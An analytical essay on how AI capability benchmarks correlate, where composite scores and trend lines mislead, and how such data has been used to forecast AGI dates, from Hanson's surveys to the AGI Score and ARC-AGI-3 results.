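*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports the results of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, while human mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

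*Safetywashing* (2024) used this pattern to examine safety benchmarks. It combined benchmarks such as LogiQA and HellaSwag into one capabilities score, based on the direction in which models' results differed most, then checked how closely results on various safety benchmarks followed that score. A close match suggested that a benchmark promoted as a test of safety mostly measured general capability.

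The pattern persists in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both found it in data from Artificial Analysis, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found it in a small set of scores from company reports and outside evaluations.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation along one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
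| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different statistical methods, and some of Zhu's 96 entries are the same model at different settings.

When tests correlate this strongly, the ranking depends less on which ones the designer picks. The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at that level, the average of six of them would correlate at about 0.96 with the average of the other six. Two designers with no tests in common would then rank most models in nearly the same order.

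This doesn't happen with every kind of test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks for the safety of AI agents, and did not infer a common safety factor. If their tests correlated at 0.22, the two six-test indices would correlate at about 0.63, so their designers could easily disagree about which model was safer.

The correlations between capability tests are also somewhat inflated. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and two of these, on European and American history, correlated at 0.97. Near-duplicates like these make a common factor look stronger. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, which is one reason Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence.

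Scores in different subjects can also correlate simply because they all rise over time. Suppose the best models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in mathematics in four successive years, and 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% in coding. The two series correlate perfectly, even if separate teams achieved the gains by unrelated methods.

To allow for this, researchers can subtract from each score the value expected from the model's release date, then check whether the remainders still correlate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, this reduced the common dimension's share from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to about 60%, on a different measure from the one in the table. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adjusted for model size instead,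 which according to Zhu reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

Much of the pattern remains after these adjustments. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date tends to be unusually good at other things too. Composite scores therefore provide some information for comparing models released in the same month, although they are more reliable for comparing models released years apart.

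### Predicting results on new tasks

A composite score is of little use to a forecaster if it describes only the tests in it. Benchmark results are closely related, so researchers can often estimate a missing result from the others, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a method for doing this. It is harder to predict whether a model will succeed on a particular task.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how little an average can reveal. It reports the results of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, on four benchmarks that are all meant to test reasoning.

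| Benchmark | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | Easier olympiad mathematics | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Harder olympiad mathematics | 13.3% |

The average is 56%, which would be a terrible prediction for either GSM8K or OlymMATH Hard.

Zhou and colleagues address this by measuring what each question demands. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question from 0 to 5 or higher on demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

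A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it should get half the questions right. The DeepSeek model's ability in quantitative reasoning is 4.5. A typical GSM8K question needs only level 2, so the model should usually succeed. Questions in OlymMATH Hard often need level 4 or 5 on at least one scale, so the model is much more likely to fail.

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues trained a program for each of 15 language models to predict, from the demand ratings alone, which questions the model would answer correctly. One way to judge such a program is to take one question the model got right and one it got wrong, then check whether the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

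| Questions to predict | Correct one identified |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% |
| Questions from tasks left out of the training | 81% |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of the training | 75% |

The model's average score would do no better than 50%, because it gives the same prediction for every question.

These results are good evidence that a detailed ability profile helps predict how a model will do on unfamiliar tasks. But the program needs a model's results on other questions to make predictions, so it can't forecast the abilities of models that don't exist yet. The best of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which came out in 2024. The questions were also text-only, and few were at the highest level of difficulty.

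Zhou and colleagues' work is evidence against the idea that a percentage measures how much better one model is than another. The DeepSeek model scored 48.5 points lower on the hard version of OlymMATH than on the easy version, although the hard version was only moderately more demanding. A percentage depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model, so the same improvement could add 40 points to a model's score on one benchmark and almost nothing on another.

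The benchmarks also often measured the wrong thing. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, none of them both covered a wide range of difficulty in the abilities it claimed to test and kept other demands low. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but success depended heavily on whether a model could find the relevant details in a patient's notes.

Zhu examined how much information is lost by using one number instead of several. Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark and predicted them from the other 11, using either a single general factor or three factors. Four of the benchmarks were meant to resemble paid work, including GDPval, which tests models on professional tasks.

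Three factors predicted these four benchmarks better than one, but they explained only about 4% more of the variation in scores. Three factors did better with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

A single number summarises a model's results on current benchmarks reasonably well. This supports using composite scores to choose between models for work that resembles the tests, but gives much less reason to use them for work that the tests leave out.

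### Will a missing ability follow the others?

Even if models improve at almost everything together, the correlations between their scores don't show that the remaining abilities will improve too. Researchers can only calculate correlations for abilities on which models' scores differ. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so their results can't show whether memory improves when mathematics does.

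A strong general factor also doesn't indicate how high the scores are. Halving every score in Ilić and Gignac's study would leave the correlations unchanged, so the general factor would still account for 66% of the variation. Psychologists find general intelligence in groups of people at every level of ability, and a group of weak AI models can have it in the same sense.

Some missing abilities have arrived alongside gains elsewhere. GPT-5 gained as many points over GPT-4 in hearing as in mathematics. But to make the gain in hearing, OpenAI had to build a system that could take in sound, which progress in mathematics would not have provided.

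ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of whether general progress carries over to new tasks. It consists of 135 handmade environments, similar to simple video games, that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. At least two people without special training have solved each environment.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18%. Both models were among the strongest of their time. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5.5, led the ECI when it came out.

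GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7%. The ability had been almost absent in models with excellent general scores, then appeared within a few months while the leading ECI score rose by only about five points. Nobody could have predicted from the ECI that it would arrive then rather than a year earlier or three years later, though an optimist could say that it did follow in the end.

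*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence for broad progress. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI on more than 6,000 tasks from an American database of occupations. AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks, with little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow areas.

Mertens and colleagues covered a much wider range of work than most benchmarks do, but they only included text-based tasks that language models could attempt. Their results make it more plausible that a model that gets better at writing reports will also get better at summarising contracts, but don't show that it will learn to do physical work such as assembling furniture.

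### Faulty tests and different set-ups

A benchmark can also give a model the wrong score for the ability it does test. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

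That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 84%. The actual maximum score could be higher if the faulty tests accept some correct solutions, or lower if there are also faulty tests among the other 362 problems, which OpenAI's figure doesn't cover.

OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which tends to raise scores. This doesn't simply offset the effect of faulty tests. A faulty test may require a detail that the problem never mentions, and a model that remembers the original solution can supply it. A score above 84% might therefore reflect better recall rather than better programming.

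Errors like these are unlikely to rank a very weak programmer above a very strong one. They matter much more when several models have similar scores near the maximum. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports two scores for the model on that benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%.

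The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize uses this harness to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage context, the information available to the model as it plays. Astra was no more capable in that test, but the harness suited it better.

Which score is better depends on the question, as with memory tools in the AGI Score. The 62.7% is fairer for ranking models because they all use the same harness. The 99.9% is more relevant for estimating what a company could achieve with Astra and some good engineering. A trend line that switched from one harness to the other would show a 37-point gain even if the model had not changed.

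In an equally weighted average of ten benchmarks, this difference alone would move the total by 3.7 points. Astra led Claude Opus 5 by only two points on the Artificial Analysis index that month, so the choice of set-up can change which of two leading models ranks higher.

Even a pass on a fair test can be misleading. ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing the games. In one, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter until the second level, which Opus never solved.

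The recordings also showed that the two models got similar scores for different reasons. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to think of the right theory but didn't stick with it. Someone deciding what to fix would need to know this and couldn't learn it from the scores alone.

### Can models with higher scores do more paid work?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects that represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

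The best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index launched. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports newer rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. In about eight months, the best result rose from six of 240 projects to about 39.

The ECI rose over the same period, so both measures show that AI improved, but they show different gaps between the leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had almost the same ECI score, but Fable 5 completed about two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5. The Pro version might have narrowed that gap, but the two ECI scores would still have been little help in choosing a model for freelance work.

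According to Human Progress's reprint of the announcement, the newer models on the index ran with stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Part of the increase from 2.5% to 16.1% may therefore have come from better scaffolding. The increase still counts as progress for an employer, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much the models improved.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval to go along with practical usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and adapt when they change their minds. A model could score 100% on the tasks without being able to do all of this.

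Researchers can avoid this limitation by looking at what people produce once they start using AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the year before.

| Output | Increase after adopting all three kinds of AI coding tool |
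|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The three kinds of tool were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own. Autocomplete increased commits by 40%, and adding agents of the first type brought the increase to 140%. So more advanced tools were associated with more coding, as someone following benchmark scores would expect, but the effect shrank at every step towards a finished product.

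Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had broadly increased since mid-2025, although it hardly changed in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in the three months after release, which the researchers estimated from ratings or downloads, had not increased in any of them.

Other studies found smaller effects on coding itself. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but increased programmers' output by only 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues also cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. These studies covered earlier tools and different groups of programmers, so they don't contradict the 180% figure, but they show why a forecaster shouldn't assume that each benchmark point adds a fixed amount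 of useful work.

One reply is that the models are much more capable, but the work people still have to do limits the results. Someone has to review the code, decide whether it is safe to release and persuade customers to try it. Demirer and colleagues find evidence for this kind of bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well.

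A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that AI's output (a) and human effort (h) both start at 1 and count equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula is

finished output = ((a⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling AI's output raises finished output by 21%. Increasing AI's output tenfold raises it by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing. The formula behind these figures is the same type of average that Fourati uses for mental abilities, but its exponent of −3 is stricter than any in Fourati's range. The similarity doesn't prove that Fourati's measure is right about AGI, because this formula combines stages of work rather than abilities.

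The reply is a good defence of the claim that AI has become much better at writing code. A 30% increase in releases is consistent with an enormous improvement in coding ability. App use is an even weaker test of capability, since better programming doesn't give people more time to use apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

The reply does less to support the claim that these gains show AGI is near. An AI that could do everything a good developer does would also be able to review code, fix its own mistakes and prepare a release. If people still do those things because the AI lacks the ability to do them well, a score based on coding tests overstates how close the system is to replacing a developer. But the AI may be more capable than its effect on output suggests if people do them because of company rules or a lack of trust.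 The GitHub data can't separate these explanations, but a company could start to do so by letting an AI handle some entire releases and counting how many need human repairs.

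## Can a date be read off the trend in a percentage?

A date can't be read off the trend in the scores published so far. Straight lines through the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 reach 100% in February 2026, January 2029, mid-2036 or never, depending on how one combines the same ten marks. This kind of extrapolation is older than either model, and enough time has passed to check some of the first dates it produced.

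### Hanson's survey

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, attended a 2012 conference on probability in AI, his old subject. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that the field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance from where it stood 20 years earlier to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

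If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years, the whole distance takes T/f years at the same pace, so T/f − T years are left. If it covers 10% in 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years and 180 are left. If it covers 5% in the same 20 years, 380 are left.

Hanson kept asking researchers about their own subfields until 2017. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists the answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The last column below shows the formula's result for some of them.

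| Researcher and year | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
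| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Some answers didn't fit the formula. Boi Faltings said that his subfield, constraint satisfaction, had passed human level 20 years earlier. Peter Norvig said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, which is real progress but doesn't give a percentage.

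Hanson asked about each subfield as people had understood it 20 years earlier, because otherwise researchers could define it in hindsight around whatever had gone well.

The dates implied by the language answers now look too late. Cardie's answer implies human-level performance in 2093 and Kautz's in 2196, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing in 2025. Their rubric doesn't cover everything in natural language processing, but that can hardly explain a gap of 68 years or more. Dollar's answer about grasping looks better, since robots in 2026 still failed at most attempts to screw in a light bulb. The researchers were right that language was ahead of grasping, but they or the formula overestimated how long language would take.

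### The same question in a larger survey

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016. The researchers estimated how much of the distance their area had covered between where it was when they started and the point where software would match people at the tasks the area studies. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) turned both sets of answers into dates, counting from 2020.

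| Respondents | Median years left from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 24 | 2044 |

The figure of 372 years comes from an answer of 5% in 2012, which left 380 years to go, eight of which had passed by 2020. Only eight people in the 2016 survey had 20 years' experience, so their median is not very reliable, but the pattern across the groups is clear. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, or that newer researchers may overrate the progress they have seen.

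The formula could also produce this pattern by itself. Suppose two researchers both feel their area has come about a quarter of the way, and neither thinks hard about the starting date. The formula gives 15 more years for the one who started five years ago and 60 for the one who started 20 years ago.

To get a date, AI Impacts had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It could come earlier if a few subfields are enough, or later if an essential subfield doesn't exist yet. The answers were also inconsistent. Those about machine learning as a whole implied 2052, while those about narrower areas implied 2064, even though the whole field should take at least as long as its parts.

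The 2016 survey also asked directly when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 2056, the same year the method gives. This seems to support the method, but the match may be luck, because other ways of asking about the date gave less consistent answers.

### Why did Hanson get centuries?

His sample could easily be biased. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, described it as people he "happened to ask about AI progress". Grace (2015) adds in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that he asked them in conversation and that their answers agreed with his own views.

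Hanson distrusts the direct forecasts more. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks people are overconfident about abstract and distant things, and he points out that rewording the question changes the timescale they give. Asking about past progress at least starts them from something they have seen. This is a reasonable argument for asking about the past, but it doesn't show that progress is linear.

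Grace suggests that respondents may have switched scales without noticing. They may think of progress as growing by a steady percentage, and so report no acceleration, while the formula assumes it grows by a steady number of points. The two assumptions can give very different dates. A field at 5% that doubles its score every ten years reaches 100% in about 43 years.

Extending the trend in a straight line also means assuming that whatever produced the earlier progress will continue. Suppose the computing power available to researchers grew a thousandfold over Hanson's 20 years. Another 372 years at that pace would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶. It is far more likely that the fraction covered doesn't rise in a straight line than that human-level AI needs such an absurd amount of computing.

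The calculation did not account for respondents' reports that progress was accelerating. In the 2016 survey, 67% said this about their own area, as did four of the nine people in Hanson's survey who addressed the question.

### A line through two AGI Scores

The AGI Score improves on researchers' impressions by using graded tasks, but it has only two data points, GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between their releases, or about 1.03 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take just under 42 months, and the score would reach 100% in January 2029.

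Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely in the next year, because of barriers such as invented answers and the inability to keep learning after training. They didn't extend the trend in scores to predict a date.

The other ways of combining the same ten marks give other dates.

| How to combine the marks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Straight line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
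| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning only | 45% | 90% | February 2026 |
| Equal weights (the AGI Score) | 27% | 57% | January 2029 |
| 30% of the weight on memory storage | 21% | 44% | Mid-2031 |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% | Mid-2036 |
| The lowest mark | 0% | 0% | Never |

The earliest forecast date has already passed. To meet it, a model had to gain only four points: one for culture, two for induction and one for adapting to changed rules. But Hendrycks and colleagues have published no score for a later model, so nobody can say whether that forecast failed.

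Fourati considers even 24% an upper bound, because the ten marks are averages, so zeros within them don't show. Correcting GPT-5's marks lowers the 24% to about 23% and moves the date from mid-2036 to early 2037. The same correction delays the AGI Score's date by about two months, from November 2028 to January 2029.

Larger errors matter much more. Suppose another grader's score for each model could differ from the first grader's by up to five points. If that grader gave GPT-4 22% and GPT-5 62%, the line would reach 100% in November 2027. If the scores were 32% and 52%, it would reach 100% in May 2031. The five points are an invented figure, because nobody has measured how much graders disagree. The error can't be estimated from the two scores either, since a straight line fits any two points exactly. Estimating it would take at least a third score, which could fall off the line.

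The projected date also depends on which model first reached a given score, and grading only two models can't establish that. Thompson regards OpenAI's o3, from December 2024, as the equivalent of GPT-5. If o3 had also scored 57%, the line through GPT-4 and o3 would reach 100% in June 2027, though o3 might well have scored lower.

### The same scores on a different scale

The straight line treats each percentage point as the same amount of progress, but someone could reasonably prefer another scale. Suppose a job needs two abilities picked at random from a long list, and a system has 57% of the abilities on the list. The chance that it has both is 57% of 57%, or about 32%. If systems are scored by that chance, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 32%.

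Squaring the scores keeps GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4 and leaves 100% at 100%. But a straight line through the squared scores reaches 100% in early 2032, three years later than a line through the original scores. A line through the square roots reaches it in February 2028.

Epoch AI uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to relate a model's capability to its benchmark scores. When fitted to the two AGI Scores, the curve rises fastest at 50%, then flattens and approaches 100% without reaching it. It passes 95% in August 2030 and 99% in October 2033. A forecaster who uses it has to choose a threshold below 100%, and choosing 99% instead of 95% moves the date by more than three years.

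All four curves pass exactly through both scores. The table shows the score each one predicts for a model released in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

| Curve | September 2026 | Reaches 95% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the square roots | 74% | November 2027 | February 2028 |
| Straight line through the scores | 70% | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| Logistic curve | 70% | August 2030 | Never |
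| Straight line through the squares | 66% | February 2031 | January 2032 |

Grading GPT-6 Astra would therefore be of limited help in choosing among the four curves. The straight line and the logistic curve predict almost the same score for it, and a disagreement of a few points between graders could hide the difference between the other two. Grading older models wouldn't settle the choice either, because all four curves lie between 41% and 45% in June 2024, halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

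The curves separate later. By August 2028 the straight line is at 94%, the logistic curve at 87% and the line through the squares at 80%. But that is only five months before the date the straight line predicts, so a forecaster would learn which curve to use too late for the forecast to be much use.

Older data can sometimes rule out a scale. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was 36 times GPT-3's, and that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Extending a straight line in hours through GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have put GPT-5's horizon at less than double GPT-4's, while assuming steady multiplication would have come much closer to the actual figure.

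The choice of curve can move a date by decades. Suppose the target is a horizon 25 times GPT-5's. The horizon would reach it in January 2028 if it keeps multiplying at the same rate, but in 2086 if it grows by the same number of hours each month as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-3's result is a good reason to reject the later date. But GPT-3 has no published AGI Score, and there is no equivalent reason to prefer one of the four curves in the table.

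### One line for each ability

Extending the ten abilities separately gives a very different forecast from extending their total.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Straight line reaches 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Already there |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Already there |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | August 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | March 2027 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | January 2028 |
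| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | March 2029 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | November 2032 |
| Memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |

In January 2029, when the line through the total reaches 100%, these ten lines add up to only 74%. Their sum reaches 77% in November 2032 and stays there.

The trend line for the total rises too fast, partly because 10 of the 30 points gained were in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both abilities now have full marks, so a third of the past rate cannot continue. To stay on the line, the other eight abilities would have to improve 50% faster than before. Gains would also have to begin in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which together are missing 23 points, and the two scores don't indicate when that would happen.

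"Never" isn't a believable forecast either. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both lacked hearing, so extending the trend in 2023 would have meant predicting that models would never hear, but the hearing score then rose by six points. A score can also stay flat while a model gets most of the way to the pass mark, because the rubric doesn't record that progress. GPT-5 gets no points for avoiding invented answers, but *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude models invented answers far less often and were approaching the human rate. Khoja also co-authored the AGI Score.

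### Are the last points the hardest?

If the last percentage points are the hardest to gain, any straight-line projection gives too early a date. They are trivially the hardest in one sense, since whichever ability proves hardest will arrive last. But that doesn't tell us whether the remaining points will come much more slowly than the earlier ones did, which is what matters for the date.

One reason to expect this is that developers tend to solve the easier tasks first. Parts of the rubric build this in. For example, GPT-5 has two of the four points for visual perception but can't earn the other two until it has mastered all five skills.

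Rare failures also matter more as a system gets better. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will succeed 90% of the time. GPT-5 faces this problem with invented answers. Khoja and Hiscott put the rate of these above 30% on the SimpleQA quiz, and the pass mark is 5%, so GPT-5 has to eliminate more than five-sixths of them before it earns a point.

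The two abilities that have reached full marks, mathematics and reading and writing, didn't visibly slow down in this way. But both suit models trained on huge amounts of text, so they may be poor guides to the other abilities. Thompson's countdown did slow sharply near the top, which is one reason the dates readers projected from it were too early, but by then he was mostly waiting for progress in robotics.

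A better argument against the claim is that one advance can add many points. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, eight depended on taking in images or sound, and another four were for producing images, video or speech. Of the 43 it still lacks, 16 are in vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that weak perception also explains the missing points for induction, because leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when the puzzles are in words instead of pictures. Much better handling of images and sound could add as many as 18 points, including those for induction. A long-term memory that works could add another ten.

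GPT-6 Astra gained its last 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 all at once, when a change of software raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard software discards the model's reasoning after every move, while the other software lets the model keep it.

The missing AGI Score points may still be hard to gain. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. If they are right, the score could climb to about 90% and stay there until that breakthrough happens, or the breakthrough could come earlier and make the last points routine. The difficulty depends on which abilities are missing, which a trend in the total score doesn't show.

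### What a usable trend would need

A usable trend would need many more scores, each with a date. Graders could start by scoring the leading models released since 2023. These scores would show whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps, and so how far off a forecast for the next year might be, though they wouldn't immediately identify the right curve.

Graders would also have to mark every model by the same rules. AI Impacts has done this with its surveys, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions as the 2016 survey. Tests of AI are harder to keep consistent because models outgrow them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations are falling behind the progress they are meant to measure. The AGI Score lets graders switch to newer tests, so they would have to mark a few older models on both the old and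 new tests to see how much each change affects the score.

A forecaster also needs to know the error in the scores. With marks from several independent graders, the forecaster could estimate that error and give a range of dates instead of a single month. The range would still be too narrow if it came from only one curve, so the forecaster should repeat the calculation with several.

Finally, someone has to test the endpoint independently of the score. A perfect result on even a good test doesn't establish that a system is generally intelligent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, made this point about Astra's 99.9%, because the benchmark's games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. For the AGI Score, researchers could give high-scoring systems and recent graduates the same unfamiliar office job for several months.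 If a system with 95% kept up with the graduates, the endpoint would be too high, and if one with 100% fell behind, the rubric would be missing something.

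## Can the missing abilities be forecast one by one?

The missing abilities can be forecast one by one, but nobody has yet published separate forecasts that combine into a date. The closest attempt is an October 2025 essay. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott) assesses how hard it would be to add each ability that GPT-5 lacked. Khoja then gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

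Forecasting the missing abilities one by one avoids the main fault of a trend line through the total score, which relies on gains in abilities that already have full marks. But Khoja and Hiscott give no probability for any single ability, so readers can't check how their judgements about each one lead to 50%.

Khoja co-authored the AGI Score, and its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, gave substantial input while the essay was being drafted. They know the rubric better than almost anyone, but they have an interest in people using it.

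Khoja's two figures imply that the yearly chance of a model passing 95% rises from about 20% before the end of 2028 to about 37% in the two years after, if none has passed by then. In that case 50 percentage points of probability remain, and 30 of them fall in those two years, which gives a 60% chance over the period. The rise makes sense if somebody has to invent something before a model can pass 95%.

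The essay later reappeared with an undated note from Khoja, who wrote that the latest models made him more confident in his forecast (Khoja and Hiscott). He didn't name the models, and he kept the same two percentages and dates.

### The 43 missing points

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances by size. "Business as usual" means incremental research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and a "paradigm shift" is on the scale of the pretrained Transformer. They don't think any of the gaps will need a paradigm shift.

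| Gap | Points GPT-5 lacks | What they expect to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | A standard breakthrough |
| Speed | 7 | Business as usual |
| Visual processing | 6 | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 6 | Business as usual |
| Invented answers | 4 | Business as usual |
| Auditory processing | 4 | Business as usual, if companies make it a priority |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | Business as usual, mainly through better vision |

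Of the other three points, one is for culture and two are for fluency, the ability to produce ideas, names or drawings quickly. Khoja and Hiscott don't discuss these, or three points in the table for adapting to changed rules, generating images or video, and scanning a complicated picture. A model that lacked only these six points would score 94% and miss the target.

The 95% threshold makes some gaps more important than others. A model could score zero for avoiding invented answers and still get 96% if it had full marks for everything else. But to reach 95%, any model would need at least half of the points for memory storage. Khoja's forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that a released model will have much better long-term memory by the end of 2028.

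### Vision and working memory

Khoja and Hiscott compare the vision of older models to that of a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to recognise a dog but not to count a crowd or mentally rotate a shape. They argue that newer models are improving quickly, and cite two tests. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can work out a scene's layout from a few pictures, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%.

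GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If each score kept rising at its pace between those releases, the SPACE score would reach the rubric's pass mark of 80% in January 2026, and the MindCube score its pass mark of 90% in mid-2027. Both dates fit Khoja's forecast, but each again comes from a straight line through two points.

The table compares the pass marks set by Hendrycks and colleagues with results for people and AI.

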